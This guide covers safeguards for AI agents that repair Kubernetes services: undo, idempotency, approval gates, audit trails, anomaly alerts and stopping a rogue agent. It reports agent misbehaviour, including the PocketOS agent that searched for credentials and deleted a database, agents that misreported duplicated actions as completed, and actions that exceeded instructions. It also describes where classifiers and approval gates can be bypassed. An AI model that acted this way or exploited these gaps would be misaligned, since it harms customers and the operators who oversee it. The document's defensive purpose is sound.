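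*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a similar controller that also gives the agent the reason for each automatic reversal. Without that reason, the agent might make the same change again.

### STRATUS and its no-regression guarantee

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turned the choice between keeping and undoing a change into a formal rule. Their system, STRATUS, repairs cloud services without human help. It has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a failed repair. The rule needs a number for how bad the system's condition is:

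severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A service agreement is a promise about performance, such as a maximum response time. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of trouble counts. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 2, a system with four alerts, three violated agreements and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 9 + 2 = 15. A complete outage has infinite severity.

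STRATUS treats each repair plan as a transaction, a group of commands that it keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs its commands in order.
3. It measures severity again. If the system is running and severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The guarantee, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression, depends on three assumptions:

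- One writer: only one agent can change the system at a time. The others can read but not write.
- Faithful undo: the undo agent restores exactly the recorded state.
- Bounded length: a transaction has a maximum number of commands, which is 20 in STRATUS.

Suppose severity is 15 when STRATUS detects the failure. Reading logs doesn't change it. If a transaction ends with severity at 15 or below, its changes stay. If severity ends higher, faithful undo returns it to its starting value. No other agent can interfere in the meantime because there is only one writer. Each transaction therefore ends with severity no higher than when it began, so severity between transactions never exceeds 15, however many repairs fail. The argument doesn't depend on the limit on transaction length, but that limit restricts how much can go wrong before the check.

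Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs, three of which appear here:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Upgrade a service to a bad image | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

In the last row, the agent scales a service to zero, installs a faulty image and scales the service back up to three copies. Severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old image and number of copies, and severity returns to 15. Severity also rises temporarily during the successful upgrade, to 22, so a rule of stopping at the first increase would have prevented it from finishing.

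#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers what STRATUS's other agents see between transactions. Customers also use the service during a transaction, and in the failed upgrade they encounter a service with no running copies and then a faulty one. A limit of 20 commands does not directly limit how long this lasts, since one command can take seconds or minutes. The guarantee therefore does not replace a canary, which avoids exposing most customers to the change while it is being tested.

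The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents read. In a real incident, traffic can rise or the fault can spread, so severity may go from 15 to 20 even if no agent acts. The rule only guarantees that the agents' own changes won't add to the damage.

A single score can also hide a bad trade-off. With the invented weights above, a change that clears four minor alerts but breaks one more service agreement lowers severity by one, so the rule keeps it. A change that deletes old orders may trigger no alert. For checkout, the shop could add conditions that no improvement elsewhere can outweigh, such as a minimum share of successful orders.

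#### How STRATUS undoes a repair

STRATUS lets an agent take an action only if the action has a matching undo. For instance, it blocks the deletion of namespaces and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Before each change to a Kubernetes object, it saves the object's current state on a stack. To undo a transaction, it restores the saved states one by one, starting with the latest. Kubernetes suits this method because its controllers work toward whatever state an object describes. Once the old description is restored, they start or stop copies of the application to match it.

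The agent also does dry runs where Kubernetes supports them, and can adjust or cancel a command after seeing the result. STRATUS blocks interactive commands and combinations of shell commands, partly because a single command is much easier to check. With GPT-4o, 10.5% of the commands would have made the agent hang without this restriction.

### How much undo helped in tests

Chen and colleagues measured what undo contributes by removing parts of STRATUS and running it on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into small cloud applications. All three versions they tested used GPT-4o.

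| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 seconds |
| No retry | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, while adding undo solved six more. This is probably because a failed repair leaves damage behind, so the next attempt has to fix both the damage and the original fault. The full system retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times in more than 30%.

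STRATUS solved half of the 18 repair problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, whether or not it could undo its changes. Chen and colleagues found that in eight problems the injected fault vanished when the affected pod restarted, because the program that injected the fault did not recognize the replacement. STRATUS could solve these problems by restarting pods one after another. The researchers warn that this may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. They also note that a version without undo can leave side effects that trigger no alert and that the benchmark would not count.

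The evidence that undo raises success comes from 13 problems and an old model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The other two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, each solved only three of the problems with the full system. A current model would probably get more repairs right the first time, so undo would help less often. Production systems would still need undo, because even a rare bad repair has to be reversible.

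### Changes that a rollback cannot reverse

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult once an application has its own stored data or has dealt with the outside world. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, handles this by giving every action a type that determines how to recover from it. The examples here are for the shop:

| Type of action | How to recover | Example |
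|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Run it again | Restart a copy of checkout |
| Reversible | Apply the opposite | Add two copies, then remove two |
| Compensatable | Take a separate corrective action | Refund a second charge |
| Irreversible | No recovery, so a person has to authorize it | Delete orders that have no backup |

In Bindschaedler's system, agents can propose only seven kinds of action, and a small trusted program checks and carries them out. Agents with unrestricted commands caused lasting harm in 90% of the live experiments, while agents behind this program caused none. In simulation, the rate fell from 77% to 4%. The program restricts the actions and the services they may affect, and it also rolls back failures, so the results don't show how much rollback contributed. The agents used GPT-4, and the design assumes that they make mistakes but that nobody is attacking them. The safeguards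 also slowed the agents, and for services that Kubernetes restarts quickly anyway, the time the model took could outweigh any benefit.

#### Deleted and converted data

Restoring a manifest recreates a database program but not the data on its disk. The simplest protection is a delay before a deletion takes effect, like the one Railway added to its API.

A new release can also change stored data without deleting any. If the new checkout saves orders in a different format, the old version may be unable to read them, and rolling back could cause a second outage. The shop can avoid this by adding the new format first and keeping the old one until no version needs it. The agent's pull request for the retry fix should not change any stored data, and a reviewer can easily check this.

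#### Messages and payments

A rollback cannot retrieve a sent email or remove a charge from a customer's bank statement. Such actions can instead be compensated for with a later action, such as a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, a method from database research that splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. Compensation can be incomplete, because a customer may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund arrives.

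Another option is to hold back outside effects until the change has passed its tests. *Cordon* (2026) stages an agent's effects and discards them if the transaction fails. In 15 trials, its rollback of an agent's workspace took a median of about four milliseconds, but a cluster that has to start old copies again will take much longer. The shop could delay a newsletter until a canary has passed, but not card payments, because customers are waiting for an answer.

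#### Other writers

The lock in STRATUS covers only its own agents, but on a real cluster, engineers, autoscalers and the GitOps controller also make changes. For example, an agent might record that the checkout service has three copies and start a repair. An engineer then raises the number to eight for a sale. If the repair fails, the undo agent restores three copies and overwrites the engineer's change.

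According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), aborting one agent's work must not undo another's. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that travels to every system it touches, so that an orchestrator can find and reverse only that task's writes. Kubernetes already helps with single objects, because each has a version number and the API server refuses an update that names an outdated one. Before it restores checkout, the undo tool should read the object again and confirm that the fields it changed still have the values it gave them. If someone has changed those fields, a person should decide what to do. Otherwise, the tool should send its update with the version number it has just read, so that the API server refuses the update if anyone writes to the object in between.

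*AstronOS* (2026) applies the same check to new changes. A result that arrives late takes effect only if it is still valid for the current version. Otherwise, the system plans a new step.

Even with one writer, later work can depend on the change. If the agent adds a setting and another team then releases a version of checkout that needs it, removing the setting breaks that release. *DART* (2026) therefore treats saved checkpoints as necessary but insufficient, and tests whether a rollback is admissible given the later work it must preserve. The longer a change has been in place, the more likely it is that other work depends on it. An automatic undo is safest within minutes of the change, and after a day or two a new pull request is usually a better way to correct it.

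### Backups outside the agent's failure domain

When undoing a change fails, the last resort is a backup, which has to survive whatever the agent did. The backups on PocketOS's own volume did not survive the agent's actions. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to the agent, even after approval for a special task, be able to delete or overwrite backups or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent may still see when the last backup succeeded and whether a test restore worked.

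An agent without delete permission may still be able to delete backups indirectly. Jarmak lists several routes, such as taking on a backup administrator's role, editing an access policy, fetching a stored administrator token or asking an unrestricted helper service to do the work. Keeping the backups in a separate cloud account with its own administrators blocks most of these routes. To test the separation, the shop can try to delete a disposable backup using the agent's identity and confirm that the storage system refuses.

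Jarmak's direct evidence for this advice is two practitioners' accounts, and no controlled comparison exists. But a team doesn't need to know how often accidents happen to check whether one credential gives access to both the data and the backup.

A second running copy of the database is not a backup, because it repeats a deletion within moments. Restoring a real backup also removes everything written since it was made. If the shop makes a backup each night and restores it the next evening, it loses a day of orders. Saving the database's log of changes continuously to the separate account can reduce the loss to minutes. Restoring a backup is still a poor way to undo a small mistake, so the shop should try to repair the affected records first.

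### Retries that cannot apply a change twice

Suppose the tool server asks a deployment service to release checkout and gets no answer. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or it may have succeeded and only the answer was lost. The release may happen twice if the agent resends the request, or not at all if the agent gives up.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services, one of them for deployments. The results for the six strongest models depended on what had happened to the request:

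| What happened to the first request | Runs in which the action took effect too often |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the answer got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents usually checked whether the action had happened and found that it had. If the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so they sent it again and both requests took effect. In the third case, the agents saw a normal success and had no reason to check. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

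Li proves that no amount of checking solves the second case unless the delay has a known limit. An agent that always completes its task when a request is lost must resend the request at some point, say after ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed by eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten, so it resends then too. A longer wait fails in the same way when the delay is longer still. In a test with delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting up to an hour before checking got 84% of runs right and took 50 minutes on average.

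The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The service carries out the action for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. When Li gave every service this feature, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key out of its first request or changed it for the second. The tool server should therefore create the key when it accepts a request and reuse it for every attempt.

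Many Kubernetes changes are safe to repeat if the tool server sends the final value it wants instead of an amount to add. For example, sending "set checkout to five copies" twice still leaves five copies, but sending "add two copies" twice adds four. A restart works by writing the current time into the deployment. If the tool server resends the same time, Kubernetes does not restart checkout again, provided nobody else has restarted it in the meantime.

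#### Repairs that stop halfway

Keys for single requests don't help much when a multi-step repair fails in the middle. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 partway through a change in four such workflows. No runs recovered with blind retries or with keys on each call. Checking the state before retrying recovered 26% of the runs. All of these were in a cloud deployment, where the check showed that the new version was already running and only the traffic still had to be moved. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

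A tool server needs a written record of such repairs. Bindschaedler's program logs the start of each transaction and every completed action, and after a crash it uses the log to finish the transaction or reverse it. However, a crash can still come after an action but before its log entry. Jarmak tested this case with a merge request. An ordinary pipeline requested the merge twice and reported success, while a guarded one requested it once, marked the outcome as unknown and referred it to a person. Stopping like this is the only safe choice for an action that cannot carry an idempotency key.

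### Rejecting writes from a replaced worker

An agent's process can also freeze in the middle of a repair. A scheduler normally gives each worker a lease, a claim on the job that expires unless the worker renews it, and starts a replacement when the lease runs out. But the first worker may only have been slow. If it resumes, there are two writers, which violates STRATUS's central assumption that there is only one.

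An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the two workers may want different things. Jarmak's solution is to number the periods of ownership:

1. The scheduler gives the checkout repair to worker A with the number 7.
2. Worker A freezes, and its lease expires.
3. The scheduler gives the repair to worker B with the number 8. Worker B deploys a fix.
4. Worker A wakes up and asks the tool server to roll checkout back, still with the number 7.
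5. The tool server knows that 8 is the current number and refuses.

The check has to be where the change happens, because a scheduler that checks only when it hands out work cannot stop a request that a worker sends later. The method comes from Chubby, a lock service that Google described in 2006, but a small team needs only one reliable database that stores the current number for each job, as long as every write to checkout goes through the tool server that checks that database. The number doesn't make worker B's request correct, so the usual checks still apply.

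### Limits on repeated failed repairs

Even when an agent can undo its changes, repeated attempts can do harm, because each failure exposes customers to a worse system for a while. If an attempt and its reversal take three minutes, ten failures add half an hour of disruption. Failures also cost money, and *Robust Agent Compensation* describes how an unexpected event during a task can set off an expensive loop of retries.

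STRATUS stops after nine retries and allows at most 20 commands per transaction, a limit Chen and colleagues chose by experiment. With GPT-4o, the success rate across all types of AIOpsLab problem rose from zero at three steps to about 54% at ten, and hardly improved after 15.

Other limits restrict how much a repair can affect at once. In traces from Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service affected a median of eight services, but 177 in the worst case. The system therefore caps the size of a group that restarts together and redirects traffic before it restarts heavily used services. Habibi and Leon-Garcia cap the number of simultaneous repairs and block a second plan for the same action on the same target. Their controller also respects Kubernetes disruption budgets, which set how many copies of a service must remain available. These budgets apply when a program evicts pods,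 but not when it deletes them or scales down a deployment, so the admission policy against scaling to zero is still necessary.

For the shop, a set of limits at the gateway could look like this. The values are only starting points, since nobody has published tested ones for production:

| Limit | Value for checkout | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Services under repair at once | 1 | Two repairs would blur each other's effects |
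| Restarts | 2 an hour | A third is unlikely to help if two have not |
| Failed repairs in a row | 2 | The diagnosis is probably wrong |
| Failed reversals | 1 | The system is no longer in a known state |

The last two limits work as a circuit breaker. Once the agent reaches either one, the gateway refuses any more of its changes to checkout until a person resets the breaker. The gateway should count by service, because a per-session count would restart from zero whenever someone launched a new agent. The breaker should still let the agent read telemetry and draft pull requests. It must never block the deployment system from finishing a rollback, because that would leave the shop stuck in the state the breaker was meant to prevent.

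A limit of two failed repairs is strict compared with STRATUS's nine retries, and it will prevent some repairs that would have succeeded on a sixth attempt. The agent can make those extra attempts in the sandbox or in staging, where a failed repair doesn't lose any orders.

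## Human approval, audit records and stopping the agent

Changes that cannot be undone need human approval, because automatic rules cannot determine whether a permitted change is wise. Reviewers have little time and attention to spare, so a team has to choose carefully what it asks them to approve.

### Which actions need a person

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries. It recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact ones, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide when the agent must ask for approval. If the agent decided this itself, it would fail to ask whenever it misread the situation, as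 the agent at PocketOS did.

The earlier table of actions and environments already sends restarts and scaling in production to a person. Three other kinds of request deserve the same treatment at the shop:

- **Actions that nobody can reverse**, such as deleting orders without a backup, if the agent may request them at all. Jarmak would keep human approval for irreversible and far-reaching actions permanently, however clean the agent's record.
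- **Requests to delete logs.** The joint guidance holds these in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it.
- **Changes to the controls themselves**, such as the agent's permissions, the alert rules or the list of actions that need approval.

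The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Running a service that takes payments hardly fits that description, so a shop that followed this advice strictly would let the agent read telemetry and draft pull requests but leave restarts to engineers.

### What the approver has to see

In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway shows the approver who made the request, the reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run difference. For a restart of checkout, the screen could look like this (the values are invented):

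```text
Action:          restart checkout in production
Requested by:    alert "orders failing", 14:05 UTC, through agent checkout-repair
Agent's reason:  copies of checkout hold stale connections to payment
Exact call:      restart(cluster="prod", service="checkout")
Dry run:         restart time changes; image, settings and copies stay the same
Measurements:    6.2% of orders fail (normal 0.4%)
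                 7.9 payment calls per order (normal 1.1)
Recent changes:  new version of checkout deployed at 13:50
Expires:         14:27 UTC
```

The agent writes only the line with its reason. The gateway fills in the rest from its own records and queries, so a manipulated agent cannot alter that evidence. In this example, payment calls per order have risen sevenfold since a release 15 minutes before the alert, so the engineer should probably reject the restart and roll back the release.

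Research on how people use AI advice supports showing such checkable facts on the screen. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Jarmak cites, people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. Explanations helped only when they changed the balance between effort and stakes. A longer justification from the agent may therefore add reading time without improving the decision.

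The approval screen can also make the engineer think before answering. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach with 199 people, for example by asking for their own judgement first. It reduced misplaced trust where explanations had failed to, but participants liked the most effective versions least. The shop could ask the engineer to name the signal that should improve after the restart. It should ask such questions only for a few important actions, or people will learn to type anything. Neither study involved approving changes to live systems.

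### Tying the approval to one call

An approval for "restarting things this afternoon" would leave the agent free to choose what to restart. Podala Narasimha instead binds each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and gives it an expiry time:

1. The gateway computes the hash when it puts the call on hold, and stores it with the expiry time.
2. The engineer approves that hash by signing in to a page the agent cannot reach.
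3. Just before execution, the gateway computes the hash again. If a single argument has changed or the time has run out, it refuses the call.

This prevents anyone from using the approval for a different action, but the agent could still run the same restart twice before the approval expires. The gateway should therefore also mark each approval as used. It can use the call's idempotency key for this, because a new restart gets a new key.

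A call can also have a different effect even when its arguments stay the same. Suppose an engineer approves "roll checkout back to the previous version", and a colleague deploys another release a minute later. The previous version is now the faulty one. The call should name the image digest, and the hash should include the revision number of the deployment settings the approver saw. If the arguments or the revision change, the call needs a new dry run and a new decision from the engineer.

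If nobody answers an approval request in time, the gateway should refuse it and pass the incident to a second engineer. In an emergency, a person may have to bypass the gate. Jarmak recommends that the system then record who bypassed it, why, the scope, the supporting evidence and what follow-up is due.

### When a rejection stops the action

An approval page can record a refusal without blocking the refused action. Jarmak built a queue for decisions that only a person could make, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts continued when a component of the gate was missing, and some commands ran without being validated. In another of Jarmak's systems, a check meant to block code changes failed to work wherever one program was not installed.

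Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which Jarmak turns into questions about a running gate. For the checkout restart, they are:

| Condition | Question for the shop | Sign that the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the outcome | Does a "no" block every route to a restart? | The tool server also accepts calls without an approval |
| Access to evidence | Can the engineer see the target and the consequences first? | The page shows only the agent's summary |
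| Freedom to decide | Is there time to think, and no default answer? | Requests approve themselves after five minutes |
| Suitable intentions | Does the engineer know which risk to check for? | Everyone assumes that someone else has looked |

The framework is a reasoned proposal without empirical validation. Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight the policies assigned to them, which is a reason to take the framework seriously. Software offers better conditions for oversight than most fields, because a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay it.

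The first condition depends mostly on the tool server. It should reject any restart request that lacks the gateway's proof of approval or whose proof it cannot check. The agent may continue to read telemetry while it waits, but it should not make other changes that assume approval, because a denial would come too late to prevent them.

### How carefully people read prompts

Most of the published figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic. Claude Code has traditionally asked the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The gap suggests that people read a plan more closely than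 a single command, although they may reject some plans as a matter of taste.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

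The testers worked in a trial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer responsible for checkout would probably check more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss because the stakes did not change, although the testers who saw the most prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

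The published counts also show how little the two checks would have added to each other:

| Who caught the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Both | 137 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so a person who clicks through the same prompts after a classifier adds almost no protection.

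Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Asking for approval of every command can therefore give a team less control than asking for approval of only a few.

### Automatic approval

In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, a model decides about most actions in place of the user:

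1. Tools that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter examines other actions and answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. A refusal comes with the reason and an instruction not to work around it. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If no person is present, the process ends.

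The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because injected instructions usually arrive there. The classifier's rules block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error. The deletion at PocketOS began with such a search.

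| Test of the classifier | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The first row matters most for a repair agent, but it represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" but had not mentioned a force-push, which overwrites shared history. The last two rows come from a later version of the classifier. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the original version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

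An outside test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 scenarios where the limits of the agent's permission were ambiguous. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. The scenarios were hard by design, and the test seems to predate the August version, so the figure is a poor estimate of current performance. The exemption for file edits still matters for GitOps, because the manifest that deploys checkout is a file in a project folder. This kind of classifier would let the agent edit it, so the change has to be checked at the merge.

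Automatic review can also make prompt injection less likely to succeed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19% of attempts when the model had full access, and in 5.8% when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. The same attacks almost never worked on the newest Claude models, even without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much Anthropic's classifier helps.

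In both articles, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves. Given the tester study, this advice makes sense only if those reviews, unlike the study's prompts, are rare, include ample evidence, and go to someone responsible for the service. The shop can let a classifier handle commands in the sandbox and ask an engineer to review changes to production. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar division, in which several agents must agree on a moderate-stakes action and a person must also approve a high-stakes one.

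### Few gates or gates on production

The OpenAI team that built a product without handwritten code went furthest in removing gates. Lopopolo explains that Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, revises until they are satisfied, and then often merges the pull request itself. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that produces few changes.

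Mistakes are easy to correct only if someone notices them quickly, can reverse them, and has users who tolerate them in the meantime. OpenAI's product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers who had signed up for an early version. At the shop, a bad release can lose orders or charge a customer twice, and correcting it includes issuing refunds and handling complaints.

The case for approval gates on production depends on reviewers having the time, evidence and authority to find mistakes and stop them. If they approve everything, the gate delays changes without stopping mistakes, and the company can blame the reviewers for the failures that follow.

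The shop can use both policies, because the code change and the manifest change are separate pull requests. Agents could merge code changes once the tests and automatic reviews pass, except for changes to tests, pipeline scripts and alert rules. A person would approve the manifest change that deploys a new version. The approval page then has to list all code changes since the last release, because the reviewer can't judge the new version from its image digest alone.

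#### How many reviews a day

Suppose a shop has seven engineers directing agents, and each produces 3.5 pull requests a day, the rate of Lopopolo's team, for a total of 24.5. The work behind each pull request would trigger 40 permission prompts, and the shop makes six releases and two restarts a day. Apart from Lopopolo's rate, these numbers and the review times are invented.

| What people review | Decisions a day | Time for each | Total a day |
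|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 980 | 30 seconds | 8.2 hours |
| Every pull request | 24.5 | 15 minutes | 6.1 hours |
| Releases and restarts in production | 8 | 10 minutes | 1.3 hours |

Reviewing every prompt requires each engineer to make 140 decisions a day. After 50 decisions, Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in 20. Reviewing every pull request takes each engineer 52 minutes. Reviewing production changes takes 11 minutes, which leaves time to check them carefully.

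A classifier with Anthropic's original error rates would wrongly block about four of the 980 commands a day. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier missed 17% of those, it would let one through roughly every six days. That command might destroy an hour's work in a sandbox without credentials, but it could destroy the database if the agent had access to production.

Larger companies reach the limit of human review sooner. Stripe's agents produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and people still review them, according to an InfoQ report that Jarmak cites. Spending 15 minutes on each would occupy eight people full time. The report does not describe how thorough the reviews are.

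### What the audit record contains

Months after an incident, someone may have to find out why checkout restarted one afternoon and who allowed it. To build the single trace that Podala Narasimha's design calls for, the gateway can create a random identifier when the task arrives, and each component adds it to its own entries. For the shop, the record could contain these fields:

| Step | Fields besides the trace identifier and time | Written by |
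|---|---|---|
| Request | Person or alert that started the task; text of the task | Gateway |
| Model call | Model and version; prompt and answer, or hashes that point to stored copies | Harness, outside the sandbox |
| Tool call | Agent's identity; tool; exact arguments; their hash; the agent's stated reason | Gateway |
| Policy decision | Version of the rules; facts they used; result | Policy engine |
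| Approval | Approver; what the page showed; answer; expiry time | Approval service |
| Execution | Tool server's identity; idempotency key; result; the API server's identifier for the request | Tool server |
| API-server event | That same identifier; identities; verb; object; response | API server |
| Outcome | Signals after the change; whether a rollback followed | Deployment system |

An audit record needs separate fields for the requester and the agent. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because they show only the agent's identity. The record should also include the model's output, because the same prompt can produce a different action the next time. The agent's stated reason should be treated as a claim and checked against the measurements, as the "confession" at PocketOS showed.

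The row for the policy decision follows He and Yu, whose evidence chain stores the context in which the system allowed a change. Without that context, an investigator can see that the rules permitted a restart but not whether the decision was based on outdated information.

The audit trail can easily break in two places. First, the API server does not have the trace identifier. It assigns each request its own identifier and returns that in the response, so the tool server has to store the two identifiers together. Second, with GitOps, the API server records only the controller's identity, so the agent's pull request and the merged commit should carry the trace identifier. The controller's log then shows which commit it applied.

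The record should also include requests that a person rejected, that expired or that the agent abandoned. Jarmak points out that a log of only executed actions makes an agent look better than it is.

### Who may write, read and alter it

Each component may add its own kind of entry to the audit log and do nothing else to it. The agent has no write access to the log, which the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends. If the agent's process has to report something, such as its plan, the gateway should store it as the agent's statement. The entries should be kept in a separate account, for the same reason as backups.

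The on-call engineers and the security team can read the record. Prompts and tool results may contain customer data or secrets that redaction missed, so the shop could give fewer people access to their full text and delete it sooner than the other fields. The agent does not need to read the record.

Nobody should be able to alter an audit entry. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute every later hash, so the shop should also copy the latest hash to another system every few minutes. A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never written. To prevent missing entries, the gateway can log each decision before forwarding the change, and refuse changes while the log is unavailable.

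### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance from May 2026 is the most specific. Besides approval for high-impact actions, it asks for:

- logs of tool use that people can read, and a unified log of exchanges between agents
- records of changes to identities and privileges
- several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs
- clear responsibility for errors
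- tested procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent

The agencies also warn that complete agent logs are large, repetitive and hard to search, and ask for storage methods that reduce their size without losing critical information.

A standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies that use AI agents to monitor them in real time, have humans intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and document escalation routes. It also requires auditable reasoning logs that support review and approval.

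American guidance is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) seek public comment on how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to connect an action to the person who authorized it. The draft sets no requirements. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A team that builds an audit record now has to choose its own format and may have to change it later.

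### Alerts on unusual behavior

An audit record helps during an incident only if something draws attention to it. Podala Narasimha recommends comparing each agent's requests to the API server with its usual pattern. In a mediated design, these arrive under the tool server's identity, so the comparison also needs the gateway's log. For the checkout agent, useful alerts would include:

- a verb or namespace it has never used before
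- many more calls than usual
- a cluster of refused calls
- an attempt to open a credential file in the sandbox, where none should exist
- a change in production that has no matching approval

The last two should almost never happen in normal work, so they justify an immediate pause. Security software that watches system calls can also end the process that tried to open the file.

Alerts based on refusals need more caution. Podala Narasimha calls a spike in refusals a strong sign of prompt injection but gives no measurements to support this. Refusals also occur when an agent's role is too narrow for its legitimate work. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal. If every refusal triggered an alert, people would soon stop reading them.

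The rarer harmful actions are, the more false alarms a team gets for each real one. Suppose an alert catches every harmful action but also fires on 1% of harmless ones. If the agents take 10,000 actions a day and one is harmful, the team gets about 100 false alarms and one real one. Jarmak advises teams to convert error rates into the expected number of cases before they switch an alert on. At the shop, uncertain alerts could go into a daily summary, and only the clear ones would wake anyone.

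### Stopping the agent

When an alert turns out to be real, the on-call engineer needs one prepared command that stops the agent. Podala Narasimha's version revokes the agent's identity, ends its gateway sessions, isolates it from the network and scales it to zero. Adapted to preserve evidence, the steps are:

1. **Revoke the identity.** The gateway stops accepting the agent. The script also removes any cluster roles and cloud access the agent has, and revokes its token for the code host.
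2. **Close the sessions.** The gateway drops open connections and cancels calls that are waiting for approval. The script stops any sub-agents and scheduled runs, and blocks the agent's open pull requests from merging.
3. **Cut the network.** The agent's pod and its sandboxes lose all connections, including the one to the model provider.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** An engineer copies the disks, the agent's stored memory and the relevant logs to the separate account.
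5. **Remove the agent.** Only then does the engineer delete the pod and the sandboxes.

In a fully mediated design, revoking the agent's identity stops new changes even if its process keeps running. The remaining steps are for cases where the design has a gap, such as a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS. A short-lived cloud credential may also keep working until it expires, unless the provider offers a way to cancel it.

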